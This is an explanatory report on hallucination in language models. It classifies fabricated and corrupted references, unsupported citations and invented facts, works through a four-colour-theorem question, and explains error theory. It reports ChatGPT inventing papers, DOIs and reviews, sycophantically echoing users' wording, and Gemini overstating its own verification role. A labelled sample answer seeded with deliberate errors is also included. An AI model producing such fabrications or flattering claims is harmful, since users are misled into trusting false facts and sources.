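# Invented facts and citations in language model answers to research questions

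## What counts as an invented fact or citation

A large language model is a program that produces text. Chat models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are large language models adapted for conversation. They answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose, but some of their answers contain false statements or cite articles that don't exist. This is usually called *hallucination*. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a theoretical paper, uses the definition in the Merriam-Webster dictionary: "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm."

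The dictionary's wording is broad enough to cover an article that never existed, a real article cited with the wrong year, and a mistake that textbooks have repeated for a century. The main reason to distinguish these is that a reader needs different evidence to catch each one.

### How a chat model writes

Software first splits the user's question into tokens, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, gloss as "words or word-pieces". A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname or a long number breaks into several. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. An answer of 300 words takes several hundred rounds. If the question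 is q and the answer consists of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the probability of the whole answer is

P(x₁, …, xₙ | q) = P(x₁ | q) × P(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

No factor in that product represents whether a statement is true. True statements often get a high probability, but indirectly, because people often write them down.

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Further training turns the result into a chat model. Training leaves patterns in the parameters, not a stored library of documents. After the words "Proceedings of the National Academy of", nearly all the probability falls on "Sciences". After the word "volume", dozens of numbers may be about equally likely, and the program will still usually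 pick one because of how developers train and test models.

Because the choice is random, the same question can get different answers on different tries. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong.

Many chat products now use retrieval, which fetches documents from the web or a database and gives them to the model before it answers. Without retrieval, the model generates a reference as it does any other text, as a sequence of likely tokens, and nothing checks that reference against a catalogue.

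### The parts of a reference

A reference identifies a publication through several fields. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for programs that check references, uses five: title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year, and a web address or other identifier. Journal references normally add a volume, an issue and page numbers. Because these fields are partly redundant, a reader can usually still find a work when the reference gets the year wrong by one.

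The DOI, or digital object identifier, is the most important identifier for checking a citation. It consists of a prefix and a suffix separated by a slash. DOI Foundation's *The Identifier* gives the example 10.1000/182, which leads to the DOI system's own handbook. According to Dublin Core's *Digital Object Identifier*, the registrant, typically a publisher, receives the prefix and chooses the suffix. When someone enters a DOI in a browser through the system's server, the server redirects them to the publication's current location. If the publisher moves the page, it updates the record and the DOI stays the same.

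A DOI should lead to one publication, and the page that opens should carry the title and authors in the reference. It is also the hardest field to guess, because publishers choose suffixes as they like and nobody can work one out from a title with any confidence. A single wrong digit leads nowhere or to a different article. This fits a pattern in earlier studies that *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews. When the cited work is real, models get the title right most often and the DOI least often, and they frequently get volume and page numbers wrong.

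### Four kinds of failure

A **fabricated reference** is a reference to a work that does not exist. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified a hundred faulty references from papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. One credits John Smith and Jane Doe with "Deep learning techniques for avatar-based interaction in virtual environments", in volume 32 of *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*. The article does not exist, although the journal does. The best evidence against such a reference is the contents list of the volume it names. A failed search in one database is weaker evidence, since databases have gaps. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of references in computing education research, therefore had a second reviewer search bibliographic databases, publishers' pages, DOIs and the general web before the team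 called a reference hallucinated.

A working link does not prove that a reference is real either. Another reference in Ansari's collection, to a paper called "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", has a valid identifier from the preprint server arXiv, but the link opens a real paper with a different title and different authors.

A **corrupted reference** points to a real work but gets details wrong. Ansari's collection includes one for "MuSR: Testing the limits of chain-of-thought with multistep soft reasoning". The reference omits two of the paper's authors, adds a researcher who did not write it, and lists the conference as EMNLP 2023 instead of ICLR 2024. A quick title search would find the paper and reassure the reader. The errors show up only when each field is compared with the publication record.

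A *corrupted* reference becomes hard to tell from a *fabricated* one when a model changes enough fields. *CiteCheck* (2026), a project on automatic detection, had to separate the two because it needed faulty references as test material. Its instructions for minor errors were to change one to three details and leave the title mostly intact. Major errors required a title that blends the vocabulary of two subfields and includes at least one made-up name, such as a nonexistent method or dataset. Fabricated references in real model answers generally fit this second description, which helps explain why they sound right to people in the field.

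Where researchers draw the line affects what they count. Shi and colleagues score each of their five fields 1 if it agrees with an authoritative record and 0 if it does not, with some tolerance for variant spellings of names and for the gap between a preprint and its published version. They then multiply the scores:

S = s(title) × s(authors) × s(identifier) × s(venue) × s(year).

If any factor is zero, the product is zero and the reference is judged "fake". By this rule, the MuSR reference and the one by Smith and Doe are equally fake. *Testing Our Foundations* would not count the MuSR reference, because a search finds the paper. Ansari counts both kinds but classifies them separately, with 66 of the hundred cases as total fabrications and 27 as partial corruptions. Those figures rest on one person's coding of cases that GPTZero, an AI-detection company, had already selected. Because these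 definitions differ, two published rates of "hallucinated references" may measure different things.

An **unsupported citation** correctly identifies a real work, but the work does not say what the answer cites it for. For example, an answer might cite Ansari's article for the claim that most of the hundred references had a real publication behind them, when the article reports the opposite. Such citations are harder to catch because no bibliographic database can expose them, and somebody has to read the cited work. *CiteAudit*, despite its subtitle "You Cited It, But Did You Read It?", tests only whether a work exists and whether its details match.

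A related error is presenting a summary of someone's real views as a direct quotation. In *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*, the software developer Simon Willison reprints a *New York Times* editors' note from May 2026 about such a case. The newspaper had attributed a remark to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader. The remark was really a summary of his views that an AI tool had put in quotation marks.

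An **invented fact** is a specific false claim that no source makes, whether or not it comes with a reference. In *An example of ChatGPT "hallucinating"?*, Boyce describes asking ChatGPT in 2023 about a Spanish expression for a swindle, *una trampa de gato por liebre*, literally "a trap of cat for hare". ChatGPT gave the right meaning, then added that the expression came from someone using a cat trap to catch hares. It more likely comes from traders passing off cat meat as hare or rabbit. A reader of the post asked the same question and got a different origin, about hunters who used cats to hunt hares.

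Invented facts are harder to check than invented references, since there may be no single record whose absence would settle the question. Boyce went by plausibility, but a dictionary of idioms would have been better evidence. Sometimes a definitive record does exist, such as a dissertation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that when three popular models were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, none gave the right title or year, which can be confirmed from the dissertation itself. Without such a record, disagreement between repeated answers is a useful warning, as with the cats and hares.

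### Outdated truths and inherited misconceptions

Some false answers have good sources because they were true when the sources were written. ISO 26324, the international standard for DOIs, was published in 2012 and revised in 2022. A model whose training text stopped in 2021 would present the 2012 version as current, and an old web page would confirm it. A reader would need a newer source to find the error, so the date of a source matters as much as its content.

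A common misconception was never true, but many sources repeat it. The history of mathematics has many, because results are often named after people who did not discover them. In 1996 Keith Luoma published a nine-question quiz on such names in *The Mathematical Gazette*. Rowlett (2024), in *Generative AI and accuracy in the history of mathematics*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 the same questions in Luoma's wording and requested one short sentence in answer to each.

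Five answers repeated the popular error. ChatGPT credited Cramer's rule to Gabriel Cramer, though Colin Maclaurin had it first, and Horner's method to William George Horner, though a simple form of it existed in thirteenth-century China. It credited Gaussian elimination to Gauss, though the method was known some 1,800 years earlier. It named Thomas Simpson as the first to publish Simpson's rule, though James Gregory had printed it 42 years before Simpson was born. It credited the Taylor series to Brook Taylor, while Luoma credits that to Gregory too. The answers on Pascal's triangle, the Pythagorean theorem and L'Hôpital's rule came close to Luoma's. The remaining answer, on the Pell equations, avoided the obvious mistake of crediting Pell but named Brahmagupta and Fermat, while Luoma names Lagrange.

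This test was small and the model is now several generations old, so the score of five in nine is little evidence about current systems. But the test illustrates the type of error well. None of the five popular answers was invented; each can be found in print. A casual search would probably have confirmed them, and it took a specialist article to show they were wrong. Rowlett also noticed that wording may matter, since "Did Pascal discover the Pascal triangle?" drew a more careful answer than "Who discovered Cramer's rule?"

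Rowlett reserves "hallucination" for fabricated answers that do not agree with the training data, and suggests that some might have appeared if ChatGPT had been free to write at length. *Innovation* (2026) uses a formal version of this view, a framework from Kalai and Vempala in which a fact is any statement that the source documents can contain, and a model hallucinates if it gives positive probability to statements outside that set. If the documents are Wikipedia, an error in Wikipedia counts as a fact, and a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks counts as a hallucination. This definition is convenient for proving theorems but a poor guide for a reader who wants to know what is true.

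A reference to a nonexistent paper counts as fabricated even if it was copied from elsewhere. One of Ansari's cases is a reference to "Neuralrgb-d", a paper that does not exist. The same reference had already appeared in the first version of another preprint, and Ansari suggests that a model learnt it there, though a human author could also have copied it.

### The dispute over the name

Many people who study these errors dislike the word "hallucination", partly because it has no settled meaning. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) lists published definitions in a table of more than a hundred entries. Some cover any response that is not factual, others cover only convincing answers that are completely made up, and one entry is an objection to the term as inaccurate and stigmatising. In 2025 Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking online sources, complained that the word had become nearly worthless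 once people applied it to every error (quoted by Willison).

In 2024 Google's AI summary included a false announcement of a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*, taken from a website of fan-made ideas. Willison called this a hallucination, but readers objected that the model had faithfully summarised the search results. He agreed about the model, but still applied the word to the system as a whole because Google was telling people something untrue.

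Psychiatrists object more specifically that a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and language models have no senses. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation", the production of a false memory without intent to deceive, though they concede that fewer people know the word. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that the term is more considerate of people with mental illness, but points out that both terms come from psychiatry and liken the program to a person. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* finds a resemblance only in behaviour: the model fills gaps with something coherent, as a confabulating patient does, but it has no episodic memory. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed.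 They keep "hallucination" as the wider term because its popularity suggests that it points to something important.

In a 2024 article, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, reject both words and argue for "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes the relevant passage from Frankfurt, for whom a liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. The Glasgow philosophers argue that a program that merely predicts the next word is indifferent to truth. A later reply, Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, argues that this misunderstands both the technology and Frankfurt, whose concern was moral. Whoever is right about Frankfurt, the label has the practical drawback that it applies equally to a model's correct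 and wrong answers, because bullshit need not be false.

Willison (2023), in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, agrees that a model has no intentions and so cannot literally lie, but he still recommends the word "lie" for warnings to the public. He argues that a new user will understand it at once and will not sit through a lecture on confabulation. The word may well be right for a warning, but it is less suitable for an explanation because it suggests that the model has the truth and holds it back.

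In this report, "hallucination" has its broad, familiar meaning of a false statement that a model presents as fact. It covers fabricated references, corrupted references, unsupported citations and invented facts. Read literally, the definition would also cover outdated facts and repeated misconceptions, so those errors go by their own names wherever the difference matters.

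## A sample question: recent changes to the four-colour theorem

Suppose someone asks a chat model, "What has recently changed about the four-colour theorem?" The subject is specialised, but the record is public, so anyone can check the answer. The question wrongly assumes that the theorem has changed. A theorem is a mathematical statement with a proof, and if the proof is correct, the statement stays true. An untrue assumption in a question is called a false presupposition, and researchers have tested how often models accept one.

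Mathematicians do publish new proofs of the theorem, check old ones more strictly and find faster ways to colour a given map. A good answer would correct the question and then report those developments.

### The theorem and its first, wrong proof

Thomas's *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* states that four colours are enough for any planar map of connected countries if countries with a common stretch of border must have different colours. Countries that meet only at a point may share a colour. Each country must be connected because a country in two separate pieces can make a fifth colour necessary. Francis Guthrie noticed the pattern in 1852 while colouring the counties of England.

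Mathematicians usually turn the map into a graph. Each region becomes a point, or vertex, and a line, or edge, joins two vertices whenever their regions share a border. Graphs that come from flat maps are planar, which means that one can draw them without edges crossing. The task is to colour the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. Extra edges only make this harder, so it is enough to deal with triangulations, planar graphs in which every face is a triangle. If d(v) is the number of neighbours of vertex v, Euler's formula gives, for any triangulation,

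Σ (6 − d(v)) = 12.

The sum is positive, so at least one vertex has five neighbours or fewer.

In 1879 Alfred Kempe tried to build a proof on this. Suppose that some graphs need five colours, and take the smallest of them. Remove a vertex v with few neighbours. The remaining graph is smaller, so four colours suffice for it. If v had three neighbours, they use at most three colours and v can have the fourth. If v had four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in that order around it, no colour is free. Kempe followed the red and blue vertices connected to the red neighbour, a set now known as a Kempe chain. If the chain does not reach the blue neighbour, swap red and blue along it, and v can be red. If it does, the chain and v form a closed loop with the green neighbour on one side and the yellow one on the other. A green-yellow chain cannot cross that loop, so swapping green and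 yellow along the chain from the green neighbour frees green for v.

That leaves a vertex with five neighbours. Here Kempe made two swaps at once, and in 1890 Percy Heawood showed that this does not always work. The proof had stood for 11 years. According to *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021), another false proof, which Peter Guthrie Tait published in 1880, also stood for 11 years.

### Proofs that need a computer

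Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken found the first correct proof in 1976. They used configurations instead of single vertices. A configuration is a small patch of the graph in which each vertex has a specified number of neighbours, and it is reducible if a smallest counterexample cannot contain it. Appel and Haken drew up a list of reducible configurations and showed that any smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them, so there is no counterexample.

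The list had 1,834 entries, and a computer took over a thousand hours to check them. Many mathematicians distrusted a proof that nobody could verify by hand. Appel and Haken corrected some relatively minor errors in a 1989 book. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof along the same lines, which used 633 configurations and still needed a computer.

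In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner wrote out a proof of the theorem in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every logical step. A sceptic now has to trust only Coq's small central checker instead of several special-purpose programs.

Even good sources on this history disagree in small ways. *Formal Proof*, Gonthier's article on his Coq proof, dates the work of Robertson's team to 1995 and spells Sanders "Saunders". Other specialists date the same team's colouring algorithm to 1996 in one place and 1997 in another. Such a discrepancy in a model's answer is a reason to look further, but people made these slips long before chat models existed.

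### Claims of a proof without a computer

Many people have hoped for a proof that a person could read and check. The best-known recent attempt is *A non-constructive proof of the Four Colour Theorem* (2022), by Jackson and Richmond, two established combinatorialists at the University of Waterloo. They used methods for counting maps, without trying to colour any, to calculate a certain number, and argued that the theorem follows if that number is positive.

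Objections came within days. *Noam Zeilberger's comments on the Jackson-Richmond Attempted Proof* identifies a claim that cannot be right. Jackson and Richmond said they had constructed a family of four-colourable maps that makes up at least 1/1458 of all planar maps, including maps with loops. A loop joins a vertex to itself, so no graph with a loop has a valid colouring. The colourable share can therefore be no larger than the loopless share, which for maps with n edges is approximately

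(4√(2/3) / 9) × (64/81)ⁿ.

This shrinks towards zero as n grows. By this formula it is already below 1/1458 at about 27 edges.

The later history is confusing even to close followers. On 30 December 2022 the Rutgers mathematician Doron Zeilberger (2022), in *Opinion 185*, called on Jackson and Richmond to withdraw their paper. According to his dated additions to that page, they had done so by January 2023 and reversed the retraction by October. The current version is from December 2023. In February 2024 Ekhad and Zeilberger (2024), in *The Jackson-Richmond 4CT Constant is EXACTLY 10/27*, showed that the crucial number must be 10/27 and that the preprint's value is wrong. (Shalosh B. Ekhad is the name Zeilberger uses to credit his computer, so an author's name that sounds invented does not prove that a reference is fabricated.) Because 10/27 is also positive, this error alone does not invalidate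 the argument, and they wrote that the matter was still undecided. A few days later Zeilberger reported "serious issues" with another part of the paper, and in September 2024 he recommended a further critique by Vince Vatter.

Users of Lean, another proof assistant, were cautious from the start. When Rute (2022), in *Four Color Theorem*, asked what it would take to formalise the preprint, one of them answered that mathematicians had not yet agreed that it was correct and might eventually agree that it was wrong. Mathematicians still have not accepted it. In October 2026 a team of specialists wrote that all correct proofs of the theorem use computers, which excludes Jackson and Richmond's proof.

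It also leaves no room for two other preprints with confident titles. Feghali (2024), in *A shorter proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, gives a 13-page pen-and-paper argument and promises acknowledgements "should the proof be approved". *A Constructive Proof of the Four-Color Theorem* (2026) treats the uncoloured part of a map as an island in a coloured sea. Both preprints are real, and a reference to either could be correct in every bibliographic field, but their existence shows only that somebody has claimed a proof.

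### Faster colouring in 2026

The genuine news concerns the practical problem of finding a four-colouring, since the theorem only guarantees that one exists. The method of Robertson's team finds one in quadratic time, meaning that the number of steps grows like n² for a map with n regions. The program looks for one reducible configuration, removes it, colours the smaller graph in the same way, then puts the configuration back, making Kempe swaps where necessary. Each round takes time proportional to n but shrinks the graph by only a fixed number of vertices, so the program needs about n rounds.

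In March 2026 six researchers in Japan, Denmark and Canada posted a faster method for four-colouring planar graphs. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger theorem than the original. Earlier proofs guarantee only one place where a triangulation can be made smaller. The new proof guarantees a number of such places proportional to the number of vertices, n, with none touching another. Some of these places are short cycles instead of configurations. A program can remove all of them at once, which shrinks the graph by a fixed fraction and reduces the total time to the order of n log n.

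Proving the stronger statement requires a longer list, of more than 8,200 configurations. The computer checks take a couple of hours on a machine with 256 cores, and the code is public so that sceptics can run it themselves. The new proof has no machine-checked version like Gonthier's in Coq. That would require a proof system with an accepted formal account of C++, and the calculation is much larger than Gonthier's. The stronger statement is therefore less well verified than the old theorem, whose truth does not depend on the new result.

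The team asked Google's Gemini to check the code and warned readers that this guarantees nothing. A footnote quotes the description that Gemini suggested for its own role, which ends with "ensuring that the software architecture flawlessly executes the deductive mathematics", though a check of that kind cannot ensure this.

On 30 October Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time*, removed the logarithm as well. When the program puts the configurations back, it needs about log n rounds of Kempe swaps, and each round can affect much of the graph. The new method first prepares the data in time proportional to n. Each round then takes only about n / log n steps, so the total time is also proportional to n. No method's running time can grow more slowly, since writing down n colours takes n steps. The method is therefore optimal in growth, but the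 constants are enormous. In the randomised version of the earlier algorithm, a random round of swaps is only proven to help a given configuration with a probability of at least 1 in 786,432.

Journalists covered both results with varying accuracy. Quanta Magazine (2026) correctly described the March paper as yet another computer proof, due for presentation in November at the conference Foundations of Computer Science. In Popular Science's *Mathematicians make a breakthrough in 174-year-old problem*, Carsten Thomassen, one of the six, helpfully explains that ten times as many regions now take about ten times as long, compared with about a hundred times as long under the old method. But the article reports that the team presented the optimal algorithm at the conference, whereas the paper accepted there has the n log n method. Geekweek's *Algorytm rozwiązał słynną zagadkę po 174 latach* gets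 the sequence right, but its headline means "An algorithm has solved a famous puzzle after 174 years", although Appel and Haken solved it after 124. A reader who saw only that headline might well ask what has changed about the theorem.

A short, correct answer in late 2026 is that the theorem is unchanged, a stronger version has a new computer proof, and a map can now be four-coloured in linear time.

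### A constructed answer

The answer below is an illustration, not a transcript. It mixes real history with errors of the kinds that the documented cases contain.

> Yes, the four-colour theorem has changed considerably in recent years. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by using a computer to check 1,834 configurations. In 1997 Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas cut this number to 663. Georges Gonthier verified the theorem in 2005 using the proof assistant Lean. In 2022 Jackson and Richmond published the first proof that needs no computer, and a later article, "A computer-free discharging proof of the four-colour theorem" (*Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series B*, 2024), simplified it to 17 cases. Most recently, mathematicians extended the theorem to countries with detached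 territories, which earlier versions had excluded. The fastest known method of colouring a map takes quadratic time.

| Claim | Verdict | Record |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem has changed | False presupposition, accepted | The statement is the same as in 1976 |
| Four colours are enough if neighbours must differ | True | Neighbours must share a stretch of border |
| Appel and Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer | True | Their proof was the first correct one |
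| The computer checked 1,834 configurations | True | The 1989 book used 1,482 |
| The 1997 proof has 663 configurations | Altered | It has 633 |
| Gonthier used Lean | Altered | He used Coq |
| Jackson and Richmond published the first proof without a computer | Altered | They posted a preprint that specialists have not accepted |
| A 2024 article simplified it to 17 cases | Invented | The article does not exist |
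| The theorem now covers detached territories | Invented | The extended statement is false |
| Quadratic time is the best known | Outdated | It was true until March 2026 |

Most readers would not notice that the number 663 is wrong, because it differs from the correct one in a single digit and nothing else in the answer depends on it. The error about Lean is easier to detect. In December 2023, Andrews (2023) asked Lean users in *Four Color Theorem* whether anyone was transferring the Coq proof to their system, and one replied that as far as he knew nobody was. The exchange would be strange if Gonthier had already used Lean.

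The statement about Jackson and Richmond is harder to classify. They did claim such a proof, so it is not an invented fact, and a citation to their preprint would seem to support the sentence to a reader who checked only the title. The error is presenting a disputed claim as an established result. The popular answers in Rowlett's history quiz similarly repeated what people had really written.

That preprint makes the invented article more believable. Someone who looks up Jackson and Richmond will find two real mathematicians and a real document on a similar subject, and may take this as confirmation of the article as well. The journal is also real, and the vocabulary fits, since discharging is the standard method for showing that a list of configurations is complete. The illustration leaves out the article's authors because any plausible name might belong to a real person, but actual fabricated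 references usually include them.

A reader can check the claim about detached territories without a database. If four countries all border one another, and a fifth has two separate pieces that between them touch the other four, all five need different colours. The claim still fits the question well, because someone who asks what has changed about a theorem expects to hear of a change to the theorem, and this is the only sentence that describes one in detail.

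A cautious reader might check three of the ten claims and believe the rest if all three hold up. People start with what is famous and easy to find, which here means the statement of the theorem, Appel and Haken, and perhaps the number of configurations. Those are the only three true claims, and a reader who picked three at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of choosing exactly them. Training text repeats famous facts most often, so the claims that are easiest to check tend to be the ones that least need checking.

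### Three cases from early ChatGPT

The documented cases closest to this one date from 2023 and early 2024. Like Rowlett's quiz, they involve models that developers have long since replaced.

Swift published the transcript closest to this sample question in *Writing graph theory proofs with ChatGPT* (2023). His father-in-law, the associate chair of a university mathematics department in China, asked ChatGPT to prove Pythagoras's theorem, the four-colour theorem, and the easier result that five colours suffice. The supposed proof of Pythagoras's theorem includes the false statement that the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle add up to the hypotenuse, but the next prompt begins, "Ok, that's great."

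For four colours, ChatGPT removed a vertex v with as few neighbours as possible and coloured the rest, as Kempe had. It called the set of colours on v's neighbours S. If S has fewer than four colours, one is left for v. For the case where S has all four, ChatGPT wrote "We can color v with any color not in S", but there is no such colour. Kempe devised his chains to deal with this case, which ChatGPT did not resolve.

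The mathematician was shocked at how good the proofs looked. He thought that the five-colour proof, which he had not read closely, could pass a harried marker, and that the four-colour one was almost certainly wrong. Swift comments that the error would be obvious only to someone with considerable expertise in graph theory. That seems too generous to the answer, since anyone who stops at the sentence and counts to four can see the problem. But readers may not stop there, because the answer is laid out like a proof, with an induction hypothesis and a closing "This proves".

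In an example from theoretical computer science, Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT about uses of graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from their labels. *ChatGPT thinks Graph Isomorphism has real applications. Is it right?*, by his co-blogger Bill Gasarch (2024), reproduces the exchange with comments. ChatGPT listed the Goldreich-Goldwasser-Halevi cryptosystem as an application, but this real cryptosystem has nothing to do with graph isomorphism. When Fortnow then asked for a specific research paper in chemistry, ChatGPT invented one, with an abstract and a paragraph on its influence.

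Gasarch could not find the paper on the web or through the journal's search page. A reader objected that the paper existed, because a set of slides cited the same authors, volume and pages. Another reader eventually identified what seems to be the real article behind the citation.

| Field | ChatGPT's reference | Real article |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Development and Application of a Novel Graph-Theoretical Approach for Molecular Similarity Analysis | Atom pairs as molecular features in structure-activity studies: definition and applications |
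| Authors | Raymond E. Carhart, David H. Smith, Robert Venkataraghavan | Raymond E. Carhart, Dennis H. Smith, R. Venkataraghavan |
| Journal, year and volume | *Journal of Chemical Information and Computer Sciences*, 1985, 25 | The same |
| Issue and pages | 1, 64–73 | 2, 64–73 |
| DOI | 10.1021/ci00045a002 | 10.1021/ci00046a002 |

The DOI is wrong by one digit and leads to an article about keeping up with Japanese chemical technology. The reference looks like a corrupted citation of a real work if judged by its place in the journal, but its title and abstract describe a paper that nobody wrote. Both sides of the argument under Gasarch's post therefore had evidence, depending on which fields they searched.

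Gasarch also admits that when he did not know a subject, he tended to think ChatGPT was right. This habit explains much of why people believe such answers. He suspects "Gell-Mann amnesia", the tendency to notice a source's errors in one's own field and then trust it in others. He flatly rejected the cryptography claim, but wrote that he could believe ChatGPT's claim that graph isomorphism helps with database indexing. He then wondered whether this was an example of the amnesia.

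The mathematicians Schmidt and Meir (2023) give the broadest of the early accounts in *Using Generative AI for Literature Searches and Scholarly Writing*. They asked the free version of ChatGPT, which had no web access, about research-level problems and the literature on them. It explained each problem competently and supplied complete references with summaries, but practically none of the works existed. The titles and summaries closely followed the wording of the prompts, so the user seemed to have found exactly the right paper. They describe this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A title that repeats the user's own phrase is therefore not evidence that the paper exists.

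Schmidt and Meir then asked about real papers. When they supplied only a link or a DOI, ChatGPT usually summarised a different paper, often one that did not exist. When they gave the full title, it produced a plausible summary that might contain false statements. The DOIs it gave were almost always wrong. When they asked for an abstract, it gave one in quotation marks that rarely matched the original in wording or substance. When they asked for a paper's review in MathSciNet, the American Mathematical Society's database, it occasionally replied that it had no access, but more often it wrote a review with a false catalogue number.

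These findings rest on two long published conversations and some further trials, without a formal count, so "practically all" is an impression, not a measured rate. In the trials, ChatGPT could recite W. B. Yeats's poem "The Second Coming" completely and correctly, but it failed with the abstract of a freely available paper that was presumably in its training data. Schmidt and Meir could not explain the difference.

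## Why language models invent instead of saying they do not know

Repetition probably explains much of what puzzled Schmidt and Meir about Yeats's poem and the abstract. "The Second Coming" appears on many web pages, while the abstract of a mathematics paper may appear on three or four. Training adjusts the model's parameters a little each time a string occurs, so it adjusted them for the poem far more often than for the abstract.

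The same imbalance affects references. Their format appears millions of times in the training text, but a particular title, year and page number may appear only once.

### Form and content

A model that was never trained on a given article can still learn from other references that the journal's name follows the title and that the last page number is higher than the first. It can also learn looser patterns, such as which journals publish graph theory and roughly which volume of a journal belongs to which year. A model could have invented the article in the sample answer, "A computer-free discharging proof of the four-colour theorem", from these kinds of patterns alone.

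A language model cannot infer an article's starting page from general patterns in its training text. Yet the chemistry reference that Gasarch reproduced had the right pages and the wrong title. One possible reason is that chemistry journals long left titles out of their reference lists, so a much-cited article's authors, volume and pages would have appeared together repeatedly in the training text without its title.

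The training objective itself does nothing to hide a model's uncertainty. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) write it as

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)],

where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x, and E is the average over real texts. Training makes this number as small as possible. If forty page numbers are equally likely, the model does best by giving each a probability of 1/40, which is an accurate record of what it has learnt. The reader never sees that record. The program picks one of the forty numbers and prints it in the same type as everything else, and 39 times in 40 it is wrong.

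### From judging a statement to generating one

The best-known theory of these errors comes from Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, who posted *Why Language Models Hallucinate* in September 2025. A revised, peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* the following April. The first half of the theory concerns base models, which have learnt to predict text but have not yet been adapted for conversation.

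The central idea is that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. We can divide a finite set of plausible texts, such as sentences that give someone's birthday, into valid texts, V, and errors, E, and assume that the training text contains no errors. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in E.

Now use the same model as a judge. Give it a mixture of texts, half of them real training text and half of them errors picked at random from E. Accept a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of wrong verdicts is err_iiv, short for "is it valid". For any base model,

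err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of real text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does.

The proof counts the judge's mistakes. Every error that the judge accepts has a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so if the judge accepts a tenth of all possible errors, the model generates those errors more than a tenth of the time. The judge may also reject some real text because it falls below the threshold. The model's output then falls below the threshold about as often, to within δ. Valid texts make up only a little of that output, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E| and all of them together at most |V|/|E|. The rest must be errors. Adding up the two kinds of mistake gives the bound, with a factor of 2 because real text and errors each make up half of the mixture.

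The minimum error rate given by the bound depends on how hard it is to judge whether a response is valid. Correct spelling follows patterns, so a good model rarely misjudges it, which puts err_iiv close to zero, and the bound does not imply any errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a model can judge whether a date is right little better than by chance. This puts err_iiv near 1/2. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005 and the error rate is near 1. The preprint reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3, an open model, was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

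All this requires δ to be small, which is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero. If the model put too little probability above the threshold, raising all the probabilities there by a common factor would reduce L, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after further training.

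Other errors occur because a model is poorly suited to a task. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spells the word first and finds the single D. A better method fixes this kind of error, but reasoning cannot work out an arbitrary date.

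### Facts that occur only once

To estimate how often a base model will invent arbitrary facts, the theory uses the singleton rate. A singleton is a question that the training text answers exactly once. If there are N training examples and |S| of them are singletons, then

sr = |S| / N.

The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by the total number of examples, including repeats. It is often loosely described as the share of different facts seen once, which can be a much larger number. If a tiny training text gives Einstein's birthday eight times and two other birthdays once each, the singleton rate is 2/10, even though two of the three birthdays appear only once.

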